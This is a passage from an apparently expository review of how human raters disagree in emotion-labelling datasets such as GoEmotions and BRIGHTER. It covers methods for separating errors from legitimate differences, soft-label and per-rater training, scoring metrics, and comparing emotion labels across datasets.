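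There is good evidence that GoEmotions contains many real mistakes, some of them embarrassing. The 30% figure probably also includes labels that are only debatable.

### Patterns in who disagrees about what

Individual examples can't show how much disagreement is systematic. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, November 2026) looks for recurring patterns in individual raters' labels for *The Old Man and the Sea*, GoEmotions and the English part of BRIGHTER.

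The clearest overlap in the Hemingway labels is between anger and disgust. Two assistants labelled most of the book. When the first chose anger, the second chose disgust 2.41 times as often as usual, and when the first chose disgust, the second chose anger 1.56 times as often. Each also combined the two labels on a single passage more often than chance would predict. So a passage that one calls angry and the other calls disgusted probably supports both labels. BRIGHTER has similar clusters. Its raters marked happiness and social warmth together 2.5 times as often as chance would predict, and anger and happiness only a fifth as often.

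Overlap doesn't explain everything, because raters also differ in how many labels they give. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli compared each GoEmotions rater with the other people who had labelled the same comments, so that receiving more emotional texts wouldn't make a rater look generous. Among the 76 raters with enough data, half were within about an eighth of a label of their colleagues' average. The most sparing gave about a quarter of a label fewer per comment, while the most generous gave almost two more and the next most generous gave 0.7 more. Generous raters have more influence over the answer key, because a label needs two votes and each extra label they give could supply the second.

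Some raters also draw the line between particular emotions in different places. The analysis covered six pairs of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, or joy and excitement. Even after adjustment for how many labels each rater usually gave, some raters tended to tick both emotions in one pair but not in another. In the Hemingway data, one assistant never combined anger with joy, while the other did so 1.31 times as often as chance would predict. Perhaps the first thinks that people can't be angry and joyful at once, which is a view about emotions rather than a misreading of Hemingway.

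Blanks can also look like disagreement, as with the assistant who gave an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 passages and added a second label just 13 times. Scoring that person on the 184 passages alone doesn't correct for this, because the other two assistants also agreed more on those passages, and the assistant seems to have picked ones with clearer emotions. Dropping this person's labels isn't obviously right either, since models did slightly worse without them in earlier experiments. GoEmotions raters with at least 100 judgments marked between 0% and 12.6% of comments as very unclear. A rater who never uses that option has to guess on comments that another rater would decline to label, and the guess enters the data as an opinion.

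Researchers can use the 0-to-3 scores in BRIGHTER to separate disputes over whether an emotion is present (0 or above 0) from disputes over how strong it is. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli measured disputes over presence with entropy, which is 0 when raters are unanimous and highest when they split evenly. They measured disputes over strength with the average gap between the scores of raters who saw the emotion, as a fraction of the largest possible gap.

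| Emotion | Disagreement over presence | Disagreement over strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fear or anxiety | .457 | between .166 and .217 |
| Surprise | .432 | between .166 and .217 |
| Sadness | .400 | .217 |
| Anger | .222 | between .166 and .217 |

Happiness had the lowest disagreement over strength, at .166. The two columns use different units, so they should be compared by how much each varies from emotion to emotion. On a scale from 1 to 3, a value of .2 is a gap of less than half a point. However, the strength figures cover only texts in which at least three raters saw the emotion, which leaves out many of the doubtful cases. So the main problem with fear seems to be deciding whether it is present, which a better intensity scale wouldn't solve.

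Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli call these patterns "signatures" rather than causes, because they worked with existing labels and ran no experiment. A rater who often ticks anger and disgust together may see both emotions, may define the words loosely, or may think of disgust only because anger is already ticked. Testing the last possibility would require changing the order of the options, which nobody did. The patterns also don't separate mistakes from legitimate differences. The GoEmotions rater who gave almost two extra labels per comment could be unusually sensitive or unusually careless. But the patterns do help researchers decide what to check. Regular confusion of anger with disgust is a reason to review the categories, while one rater's odd profile is a reason to review that rater's work.

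### Confidence and background

Raters often know when their own judgment is unreliable. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, had three master's students read 700 sentences from blogs, fiction, film subtitles and other sources and decide whether each was emotional or neutral. The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 3. All three agreed on 392 sentences, and Fleiss' kappa was .34. For "emotional" judgments, kappa was .39 among those made with top confidence and about zero at the two lower levels.

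When two of the students disagreed, the one who saw an emotion was usually unsure and rated it as weak. For example, one student labelled 11 sentences emotional that another labelled neutral, but never with top confidence. Such disagreements are milder than the labels make them look, because neither person would insist on their answer.

Cleaning the data by treating hesitant labels as neutral can raise agreement simply by removing most of the emotion. When Troiano and colleagues applied a strict cut-off for strength, the number of unanimous sentences rose from 392 to 626, but the number of those that were emotional fell from 304 to 7. A strict cut-off for confidence left 56 unanimous emotional sentences. Confidence also rose with strength, with correlations of .50 to .64, so a rule that removes hesitant labels will mostly remove subtle emotions. It also won't catch confident mistakes, and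 the people who read a cheer as anger may have been quite sure.

Readers' background and personality have only a small effect on how often they agree, at least for event descriptions. In crowd-enVENT, where readers filled in a short personality questionnaire, two readers who both scored high on agreeableness chose the same emotion 54% of the time, compared with 49% for two who scored low. Pairs of women agreed 55% of the time and pairs of men 49%. Two readers who had both lived through a similar event agreed no more often than two who hadn't (47% compared with 48%). Education and ethnicity made no substantial difference. None of these factors had much effect on how often readers identified the writer's own emotion.

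Personality may matter more when raters are asked how a text makes them feel. *Persona-E²* asked its 36 raters this and also gave them two personality tests. If people with different personalities report different reactions, the difference is legitimate because each of them is describing their own feelings. But similar raters still disagree a great deal, as the three Hemingway assistants did, even though all were women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of one research group.

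### Asking raters to look again

Another approach is to let raters correct themselves. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of statements, giving each pair as many labels as they liked and a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own reason.

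In one item, the first statement was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One rater had answered that the second follows from the first, but on review all four raters, including that one, rejected the reason. Another had answered "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That rater later withdrew the label, although two of the other three accepted the reason. The "contradiction" label is an error under the definition, but a vote among the other raters would have kept it.

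| Labels that count | Agreement (alpha) | Average labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | .35 | 1.76 |
| Labels whose own authors still accepted a reason | .50 | 1.50 |
| Labels with a reason that at least two of the other three raters accepted | .69 | 1.28 |

The raters themselves judged about 15% of the distinct labels to be errors. Many items still had more than one label after the raters withdrew these, so mistakes and legitimate differences both make up a real part of the disagreement. The rise in alpha is less informative, because removing labels that other raters reject is bound to raise agreement, whether or not those labels were wrong.

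Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether anyone could find the errors without asking the people who had made them. They used different methods to rank the labels from most to least suspicious, then counted the errors in each top 100. A random ranking would have about 15. Ranking by the other raters' verdicts on the reasons gave 47, and ranking by GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, gave 46. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen a label gave only 35. Unpopular labels are more likely to be errors, but the raters who gave the least popular labels still stood by most of them after a month. A benchmark that discards every single-vote label will therefore lose many considered judgments along with the errors.

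For emotion, this procedure would separate slips from considered judgments very well, and it would help with vague instructions, because raters could see how others had understood the task. It would help less with unfamiliar idioms. A rater who doesn't know that "let's go" is a cheer will still accept the reason "the writer is shouting" a month later, unless someone else's reason explains the phrase. Raters may also give up a good minority reading when three others give plausible reasons against it, though hiding the names reduces that pressure. The method is also slow, with each rater spending about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second for 500 items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds to estimate how hard each item is and how consistently each rater differs from the others, which a single round of labels can't separate nearly as well.

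### Asking a model to copy a label

A language model costs less than a second round of human work. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, start from a useful definition: a label is reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. Their test, which they call Label-in-a-Haystack, works as follows:

1. The researchers give a model a prompt with several labelled examples. One of them is the text they want to check, with its existing label.
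2. They then ask the model to label that same text, without telling it to copy.
3. If the model returns the existing label, the label passes.
4. If it returns something else, although the answer is already in the prompt, they flag the label and treat the model's answer as a possible correction.

This should be more tolerant than asking a model for its own label and rejecting any label that differs. A model will usually repeat a label that it rates as less likely but possible, so only very implausible labels should fail.

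On tweets labelled with 11 emotions, the stronger models generally copied the dataset's labels far more often than random ones, and when the prompt contained a random label, their answers tended to be closer to the original. Results on GoEmotions were weaker, even after the researchers grouped its 27 emotions into seven. GPT-4o copied many random labels there, so a label that passes the test may still be wrong.

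The models accepted individual raters' labels at similar rates, even when those raters seldom agreed with each other, but rejected the combined labels more often. The comment about waiting since September helps explain this. "Approval and relief" and "approval and desire" are both coherent readings of it, but approval alone is only what remained after the vote.

Chochlakis and colleagues also asked people to check the flags. On the tweets, people agreed with GPT-4 and GPT-4o about which labels were unreasonable more often than expected by chance, and they tended to prefer those models' corrections over the original labels. But the judges were six male students aged 20 to 28, all colleagues of the researchers, so other people may not share their preferences.

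Correcting the GoEmotions labels had very little effect on a classifier trained with them. Its F1, pooled over the emotion groups, was .652 with the original labels and .653 when the researchers corrected the whole dataset, including the labels used for scoring. When they corrected only the training data, it fell to .642. F1 would be expected to fall if the corrections were good and the original scoring labels contained errors, but also if the corrections were bad. Öhman and Koufakou got similarly small and mixed results when they had a language model revise suspicious labels in three training sets. It changed the labels of 31 texts in GoEmotions, 10 in BRIGHTER and 21 in XED, a set of film subtitles. Scores improved slightly on GoEmotions, got worse on BRIGHTER and were mixed on XED.

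The serious danger is that the model's judgment replaces a minority reading. The method treats a label as suspect when the model finds it very unlikely, and a reading that is common in a small community may be rare in the model's training text. Chochlakis and colleagues found some evidence of this with posts containing slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Each post has two sets of harm labels, one assuming that its author belongs to the group and one assuming that its author doesn't. The models reproduced the labels for outsiders noticeably better. The researchers therefore warn against treating the model as an oracle and suggest showing flagged texts to the original rater again instead of overwriting the label. This is a better use of the method, because the rater may have made a mistake or may have relevant knowledge that the model lacks.

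### Rules and personal judgment

Whether a label is a mistake also depends on the instructions raters were given. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite raters to give their own view, from prescriptive ones, which tell them to apply a rule even if they disagree with it. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

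| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rater personally feels the post is hateful | 74% | .20 |
| Whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | .78 |
| Whether it meets the criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | .15 |

The detailed guidelines reduced disagreement, but raters given only a short definition disagreed as much as people giving their personal opinions. The two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so the raters with the short definition apparently fell back on their own views.

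When raters follow a detailed rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it has a gap, and both can be fixed. Röttger and colleagues argue that under descriptive instructions, a dissenting label may be a sincere opinion or an error, and that kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the raters were.

Most emotion benchmarks fall awkwardly in between. The GoEmotions raters had a table of short definitions and examples, which is closest to the third group's guidance. Stricter guidelines could have settled many of Surge AI's examples in advance, for instance by telling raters that swearing alone isn't evidence of anger and that sarcastic praise counts as annoyance. But no rule could have given raters the photograph behind the bodybuilding joke. A rule that always labels the guitar player's satisfaction as pride rather than joy would make raters agree,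 but it wouldn't make pride any more accurate. Röttger and colleagues make a related point about hate speech, where someone has to decide which belief the guidelines will enforce and may leave out the people with the most at stake.

Descriptive labelling, which is meant to record how a population responds, requires dozens or even hundreds of raters from that population for each text. Most emotion benchmarks have three to five.

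Training raters together has much the same effect as a rule. Du, Labat and colleagues, in *Unimodalities Count as Perspectives in Multimodal Emotion Annotation*, had three students label clips alone, spend four hours labelling some together and debating their choices, and then label 30 clips alone again. Agreement rose where it had been low, but the variety of views shrank. The discussion may have corrected misunderstandings or taught the students to give the same answer, and the agreement score would rise either way. Du, Labat and colleagues recommend moderate training that leaves room for individual views. Keeping the labels from before and after the discussion would let a researcher check which ones changed and ask why.

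## Training and scoring models on disagreement

When a dataset keeps every rater's answer, researchers can train a model on the disagreement among raters and score how well the model predicts it. The simplest method replaces each yes-or-no label with a soft label, the share of raters who chose the emotion. If three of five raters see fear in a comment, the hard label by majority rule is "fear" and the soft label is .60.

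### Scoring a probability against a share

Suppose one model gives the comment a probability of .95 for fear and another gives it .60. With a cut-off of .5, both predict fear and match the hard label, so F1 scores them equally. But two in five readers see no fear in the comment, and the first model gives that reading a probability of only .05.

Cross-entropy compares the model's predicted probability of fear, p, with each rater's answer. Each rater who saw fear adds a penalty of −ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm, and each rater who didn't adds −ln(1 − p). The penalty is high when the model gave the rater's answer a low probability. The score is the average penalty over the raters, so lower is better.

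| | Model that gives fear .95 | Model that gives fear .60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for each rater who saw fear | .05 | .51 |
| Cost for each rater who saw none | 3.00 | .92 |
| Cross-entropy, three raters against two | 1.23 | .67 |
| Cross-entropy against the hard label | .05 | .51 |

The first model's 1.23 is (3 × .05 + 2 × 3.00) / 5. Scoring against the hard label treats all five raters as if they had chosen fear, which reverses the models' ranking.

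Training reduces the same quantity. Each step moves the model's output towards the target by an amount that depends on the gap between them. A model that gives fear .60 is .40 short of a hard label, so training pushes it towards certainty. The soft label matches the model's output, so training leaves the output unchanged.

No model can score below .67 on this comment, because its raters disagreed and cross-entropy can reach zero only when raters are unanimous. A perfect prediction for a divisive text can therefore score worse than a mediocre prediction for a text that raters agree on. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on datasets with disagreement, found that cross-entropy scores couldn't be compared across datasets for this reason. Subtracting each text's minimum possible score from its actual score would give a perfect prediction a score of zero on every text.

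### Three targets for one novel

Ohman and Koufakou tested whether soft labels make better training targets, using their three assistants' labels for *The Old Man and the Sea*. They trained BERT with three versions of the answers:

- The hard target marks an emotion as present if any rater chose it.
- The vote-share target gives the share of raters who chose it, counting only those who labelled the passage.
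- The intensity-weighted target also multiplies each vote by the rater's intensity score, rescaled from 0–10 to 0–1.

For the line "That's very kind of you", one assistant chose sadness, surprise and trust, and the other two chose joy and trust. The vote shares are 1 for trust, .67 for joy and .33 each for sadness and surprise. The hard target contains all four emotions, but a majority vote would keep only joy and trust. "Hard" therefore has a different meaning in GoEmotions, which discards single votes.

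| Training target | Macro-F1, all three raters | Cross-entropy, all three raters | Macro-F1, without the sparse rater | Cross-entropy, without the sparse rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | .616 | .681 | .606 | .717 |
| Vote share | .589 | .577 | .588 | .564 |
| Intensity-weighted | .607 | .548 | .591 | .578 |

The "sparse rater" is the assistant who supplied an emotion for only 184 passages. With or without that person's labels, the hard target gave the best F1, but both soft targets gave much better cross-entropy than it did.

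The F1 result is partly a product of how the models were scored. F1 needs a yes-or-no key, and the only one the paper defines is the hard target, so the model trained on that target was scored on the same kind of answer it had learned to give. The differences are also small. Ohman and Koufakou ran each model once and tested it on a held-out fifth of the data, or roughly 320 passages. They also used those passages to decide when to stop training and where to set the cut-off, so the .009 gap between the hard and intensity-weighted targets could easily disappear with another split.

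Cross-entropy separates the models more clearly, but the gain looks modest next to a model that ignores the text. Raters who labelled a passage gave it about two of the eight emotions on average, so the mean share of raters choosing an emotion is a little over a quarter. The vote-share model scored .577, no better than a model that answered .26 for every emotion in every passage, which would score about .58. Always answering .50 would score .69, and matching every share exactly would score just under .2. The lower cross-entropy from soft targets may therefore come mostly from avoiding extreme probabilities, and it is weak evidence that the model can tell which passages divide readers.

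The intensity result has a further problem, because two papers describe the ratings differently. Ohman and Koufakou report that the assistants rated each emotion they selected. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, which appeared later in 2026, reports that the assistants gave each passage one overall rating, which can't be tied to individual emotions. An assistant who saw strong fear and slight anticipation could record .8 and .2 under the first procedure, but only a single number for both under the second.

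The later description is probably right, since the paper gives it as the reason for leaving these ratings out of its analysis of intensity. If so, the weighting can't separate a passage's strong emotions from its weak ones, although Ohman and Koufakou explain its benefit that way. It can only lower the targets for passages that raters found mild and give more influence to raters who use high numbers. The benefit also isn't stable, since the intensity-weighted model has a slightly worse cross-entropy than the vote-share model when the sparse rater is excluded.

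A broader comparison gives soft labels better support. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared 14 training methods on six datasets in which raters' labels varied, using six metrics. Training on soft labels, or on the separate labels of individual raters, did best across the metrics. Both beat training directly on the team's new metrics.

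One of those new metrics, soft micro-F1, was among the best for scoring. It draws on fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a set to a degree. The overlap between two degrees is usually defined as the smaller one, so if a model gives fear .95 when the share of annotators who chose it is .60, the overlap is .60. The score here is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two values, which is .77, while a model that gives .60 scores 1. Unlike cross-entropy, soft micro-F1 has the same best value on every dataset.

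### Predicting each rater

The share of raters who chose a label doesn't show which raters disagreed. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models to predict each rater's label, partly because majority votes can be inconsistent. If two posts contain the same phrase but are rated by different panels, and only one panel finds the phrase offensive, the posts get opposite labels. Each rater may still have been consistent, and a model trained on individual raters' labels can learn those consistent judgments.

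Their most successful design was a single BERT model with a separate output for each rater. Training updates each output only on texts its rater labelled, but the outputs share all the earlier layers, so each one also benefits from texts its rater never saw. At test time the model predicts every rater's label, and a majority vote gives a single answer when one is needed.

On 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had checked for hate speech, this model reached an F1 of .595 on the majority label, against .573 for a model trained on that label directly. Training a separate model for each rater did worse (.535) and took seven times as long.

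The per-rater model had less success on GoEmotions, where Davani and colleagues treated Ekman's six emotions as six yes-or-no tasks. With 82 outputs, one per rater, it beat the ordinary model only on joy and sadness. Many raters had labelled too few comments for the model to learn from. Six had labelled fewer than 100 in the training set, and raters marked fear on only 1.6% of comments on average, so a rater with 100 comments would contribute one or two examples of it. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the per-rater model beat the ordinary one on four emotions and trailed it on disgust and joy. Each of the four leads was less than a point, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

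The per-rater model was better at predicting disagreement. Davani and colleagues used the spread of its predicted votes to measure uncertainty. For every emotion except joy in the full dataset, this measure correlated more strongly with the spread of the real votes than two standard uncertainty estimates from the ordinary model did. Training took slightly longer, at 6.1 minutes per pass through the data instead of 5.2.

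Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, dealt with the shortage of labels per rater by grouping raters who tend to agree. They calculated the agreement between every pair of raters on the texts both had labelled, and used a standard clustering method to sort the raters into three or five groups. The model then predicted each group's labels instead of each rater's.

Grouping raters requires a dataset with more raters than ratings per text, and only some of the 40 datasets for sentiment, emotion and hate speech qualify. The table shows macro-F1 for the five emotion datasets that do, using the best of three model designs for individual raters and for groups.

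| Dataset | Trained on majority vote | Best model of individual raters | Best model of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (GoEmotions, six emotions) | .460 | .555 | .604 |
| Hausa | .690 | .670 | .716 |
| Oromo | .417 | .617 | .611 |
| Somali | .477 | .496 | .498 |
| Tigrinya | .480 | .524 | .562 |

Grouping beat the majority vote on all five datasets and the individual raters on four, though by almost nothing on Somali. The large gain on GoEmotions is doubtful because some of the .144 difference may come from a change of encoder. The .460 score matches the average of the six scores that Davani and colleagues got from BERT, while Belay and colleagues built their grouped models on XLM-RoBERTa.

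Belay and colleagues also scored every model against majority-vote labels, as Davani and colleagues did on GoEmotions. This test can show that individual labels help a model predict the majority, but not that the model preserves minority readings, because it gives no credit for them. The groups of raters may not represent points of view. Two raters can end up in the same group because both tick many emotions, or because both give up easily on unclear comments.

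### The 2025 competition

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements tests models on data that keeps each annotator's label. The four datasets in the 2025 edition cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference, but not emotion (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

Teams could enter two tracks. In the soft-label track they predicted the spread of answers to each text, and in the perspectivist track they predicted each named rater's answer.

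The organisers dropped cross-entropy, which the 2023 edition used, because later research found that it behaves counterintuitively. For irony and inference they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of raters see irony and the model predicts 70%, the distance is 0.1 for "ironic" plus 0.1 for "not ironic", or 0.2.

Manhattan distance ignores the order of points on a scale, so for sarcasm and paraphrase they used Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. In one sarcasm item, Steve says "hi" and gets "hi" in return. Four raters scored the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. A model that puts all its probability on 2 has a Wasserstein distance of .75, while one that puts it all on 6 has a distance of 4.25. Their Manhattan distances are much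 closer, at 1.5 and 2.

In the perspectivist track, the organisers counted wrong labels for irony and inference. For the two scales, they divided the average distance between predicted and actual ratings by the scale's range. Predicting 2 for all four of Steve's raters is off by .75 on average, which gives .15 when divided by the range of 5.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tracks, with a baseline that always gives the most frequent spread or answer from the training data. Lower scores are better, and distances aren't comparable across datasets.

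| Dataset | Texts | Spread: baseline | Spread: Opt-ICL | Each rater: baseline | Each rater: Opt-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 1.170 | .746 | .239 | .156 |
| Irony | 18,778 | .518 | .422 | .316 | .289 |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 3.231 | 1.200 | .362 | .119 |
| Inference | 500 | .595 | .449 | .345 | .270 |

Opt-ICL is a large language model trained first on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's labels, it uses a prompt containing as many of that person's earlier labels as will fit. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which also shows a language model examples from each rater, ten at a time. Both systems then combined the predicted labels to estimate the share of raters choosing each label, as did the third-placed system, a much smaller BERT model. Predicting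 each rater's labels therefore seems to be a good approach even when only the overall distribution matters.

Examples of a rater's past labels improved models more than facts about the rater did. The Opt-ICL team found that age, gender and similar details made a negligible difference, although another team's RoBERTa model improved when given raters' nationality and ethnicity.

The irony dataset is probably the most relevant of the four to emotion labelling, since its texts are short posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit with about five raters each. Individual raters' labels were also hardest to predict on this dataset. The baseline got 31.6% of them wrong and Opt-ICL 28.9%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Systems made large gains on the paraphrase and inference datasets, where the same four people labelled every item and wrote down their reasons, and the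 top systems used those reasons. A written reason can reveal the label it supports, and emotion benchmarks rarely include written reasons.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore doesn't show whether a model can predict the ratings of people it has no examples from, as a company would need it to do to predict how its customers will read a message.

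### Shares from three raters

Most emotion datasets have only a few ratings per text, so the share of raters who choose a label is a rough estimate. Suppose half of all suitable readers would see fear in a comment. With three raters, the standard error of the share, its typical distance from the true value, is √(.5 × .5 / 3), or about .29. The share can't be .50, since three raters can produce only 0, .33, .67 or 1. All three will agree a quarter of the time, making an evenly divisive comment look unanimous. Reducing the standard error to .10 takes 25 raters.

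Small panels of raters are a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how divisive one particular comment is. They matter less for comparing models over thousands of comments, if the metric is cross-entropy. Each rating adds a separate term to the loss, so the errors from small panels average out, and over enough comments a model that predicts the true share of raters choosing each label gets the best score.

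Manhattan distance lacks this property. Suppose one reader in ten would see fear in a certain kind of comment, and each comment has three raters. A model that correctly predicts .10 will miss the share of raters who recorded fear by an average of .15, because that share is usually 0 and occasionally .33 or more. A model that predicts 0 will miss by an average of .10. With small panels, Manhattan distance can therefore give a better score to a model that ignores the minority readings its users want it to capture.

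Raters can also report how confident they are in each label, and *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) uses this to build soft labels from a small pool of raters. Two hesitant votes for fear and one confident vote against it then give a soft label below the .67 that equal weighting would produce. The paper tests this with ordinary F1 on texts where raters largely agreed, so it shows that confidence can help a classifier get clear cases right, but not that the soft labels match the shares in a larger population. With emotion labels, the adjustment could also underrepresent subtle emotions, as discarding hesitant labels does.

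### Different records behind the same share

Even exact shares leave out how the labels fitted together. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* gives three sets of ratings that can lead to the same numbers:

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Fear | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| fear | fear | anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
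| fear and anticipation | fear | left blank | 2/3, or 1 if the blank doesn't count | 1/3, or 1/2 if the blank doesn't count |

In the first row, one rater saw anticipation alongside fear, while in the second, anticipation is an alternative to fear. The shares don't distinguish these cases, but the difference might matter a great deal to a writer of suspense fiction, who may want to know whether readers feel both emotions at once or some feel one and some the other.

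Some ways of calculating shares lose even more information. When Inoshita and colleagues compared language models with GoEmotions raters, they rescaled the shares for each comment to add up to 1. This makes complete agreement on two emotions look like an even split. For example, anger and disgust each get .50 whether every rater ticks both or half the raters tick only anger and the other half only disgust.

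Averaging ratings of an emotion's strength can also hide disagreement. On BRIGHTER's 0-to-3 scale, four raters who all give sadness a 1 have the same average as two who give it 0 and two who give it 2. The first group agrees that the text is mildly sad, while the second disagrees about whether it is sad at all.

A per-rater model avoids some of this because it can learn that one person tends to combine fear with anticipation and another treats them as alternatives. But Davani and colleagues trained a separate model for each emotion, so their models couldn't learn such combinations.

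### The people behind the share

A share of .60 describes only the people who did the rating. For GoEmotions, these were some of 82 English speakers in India, and for the Hemingway passages, they were three women in their mid-twenties from one research group. Adding raters from the same pool reduces noise but doesn't make the pool more representative of other people.

Keeping each rater's labels separate makes a partial remedy possible. Davani and colleagues suggest that a platform could train one model on raters with different values and adjust its predictions to suit the platform's community. Belay and colleagues describe an earlier method called jury learning, in which a user picks the mix of people whose predicted labels should count. A forum for older gamers, for example, could choose a jury of older gamers. Both approaches need raters from the relevant community, because reweighting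 the labels of 82 Indian raters can't reproduce how a regular on an American bodybuilding forum would read a comment. Jury learning also needs details about the raters, such as their age and education.

### When a program has to decide

A model can predict a probability for an emotion label even when an application needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a support team should send a message to a specialist. The decision can come after the prediction, as Davani and colleagues recommend, with a cut-off that depends on the consequences. Many researchers, however, regard the need for a decision as a reason to keep using hard labels.

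If overlooking an angry customer costs a company four times as much as checking on a calm one, the company minimizes its expected cost by checking whenever the probability of anger is above 1 / (1 + 4), or .20. A model trained on majority votes is poorly suited to this rule, because a message is labelled "not angry" in its training data whether 30% of raters saw anger or none did. A model can therefore be trained on the proportion of raters who saw anger even when its output is used to make a yes-or-no decision.

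The predicted disagreement can also identify cases that a person should check. In the hate speech data, the average spread of the per-rater model's predicted votes was .049 when the majority of those votes was right and .170 when it was wrong, out of a maximum of .25. Some errors had almost no spread, so choosing cases by spread would miss them.

The rule works only if the share measures what the company cares about. If 30% of raters see anger in a message, that does not mean there is a 30% chance that its writer is angry. For example, every rater may miss the anger of a customer who writes politely.

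### Releasing individual labels

Every method in this section except vote shares needs the original ratings, and many datasets don't include them. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail in released datasets. Most commonly, a dataset has only the combined label. Some add the share of raters behind each label, others give each rater's labels under an anonymous number, and a few also include information about the raters, such as age or political views.

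To show what combining labels hides, Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well each GoEmotions rater agreed with the majority label on the comments that person had rated. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below .3. Agreement with the majority varied less between raters for joy. Some of the low values must come from the rarity of disgust and from raters with few comments, but each rater's own vote counted towards the majority, which would tend to raise agreement. The majority label for disgust is thus a poor record of how about a third of the raters used the word.

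In a separate sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters, White raters had an average kappa of .42 with the majority and Black raters .37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation weren't significant. The standard deviation within each racial group was about .26, so race is a poor predictor of how far an individual rater departs from the majority. But a voting rule that slightly favours one group on every text can still skew a whole dataset.

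Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing each rater's labels, along with information about the raters where this can be done responsibly, and documenting how the project recruited raters and assigned texts to them. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* adds that a dataset should distinguish a blank from a judgment that no emotion is present, and that each rater should keep the same anonymous number throughout. Stable numbers made it possible to identify the GoEmotions rater who gave almost two more labels per comment than colleagues did.

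Publishing each rater's labels takes little extra storage, and anyone who wants a majority vote can still calculate one. But privacy is a reason for caution. In a small team, a rater's answers to thousands of emotional texts could identify them if published with their age, ethnicity and politics, so a project with three raters may have to publish the labels and withhold most of what it knows about the raters.

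## Whether the same label means the same thing in different datasets

Researchers who want to track fear across millions of posts can't pay raters to read them all, so they usually train a classifier on an existing dataset and treat its fear scores on the posts as measurements of fear. This works only if "fear" in the training data means roughly what the researchers mean by it.

### Two thermometers

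If two thermometers hang outside the same house and one always reads three degrees higher, they still rank days in the same order, and subtracting three from the higher reading makes them match. But if one hangs where the afternoon sun reaches it, it reads too high on clear days and not on cloudy ones, so the two may rank the same days differently. A conversion chart can't fix this, because a reading of 25 degrees doesn't show whether the sun was out.

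Social scientists say that an instrument has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups or settings. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the standard test for questionnaires, which models each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × underlying attitude + error

The loading is how much the answer changes with the attitude, and the intercept is the expected answer when the attitude is at zero. If the loadings are the same in two countries, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to age in each. To compare the countries' averages, they also need equal intercepts. If people in both countries are equally worried but those in one tend to answer a point higher, the averages will differ by a point.

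### One model with three outputs

In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou asked a similar question about emotion classifiers but did not run the formal test. They compared GoEmotions, the English part of BRIGHTER, and XED, a set of film subtitles. For XED, Öhman, Pàmies and colleagues (2020) had raters, mostly university students, label single lines of dialogue out of context.

| | GoEmotions | XED | BRIGHTER (English) |
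|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 54,263 Reddit comments | 27,202 subtitle lines | 5,643 sentences from personal stories on Reddit or about bodily signs of emotion |
| Emotions in the final list | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| Whose emotion | The writer's | The speaker's | What most people think the speaker felt |
| Rule for a gold label | Two votes from three to five raters | Usually two votes from three raters | Two votes and an average strength above 0.5 on the 0-to-3 scale |

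The three lists share anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Öhman and Koufakou trained a single RoBERTa model on all three datasets, with a separate output for each. Each output was trained only on its own dataset's labels but could score any text, so they could compare, for example, the GoEmotions and BRIGHTER outputs for fear on the same BRIGHTER texts. Five emotions and six ordered pairs of datasets gave 30 such comparisons. They trained the model three times and averaged the results.

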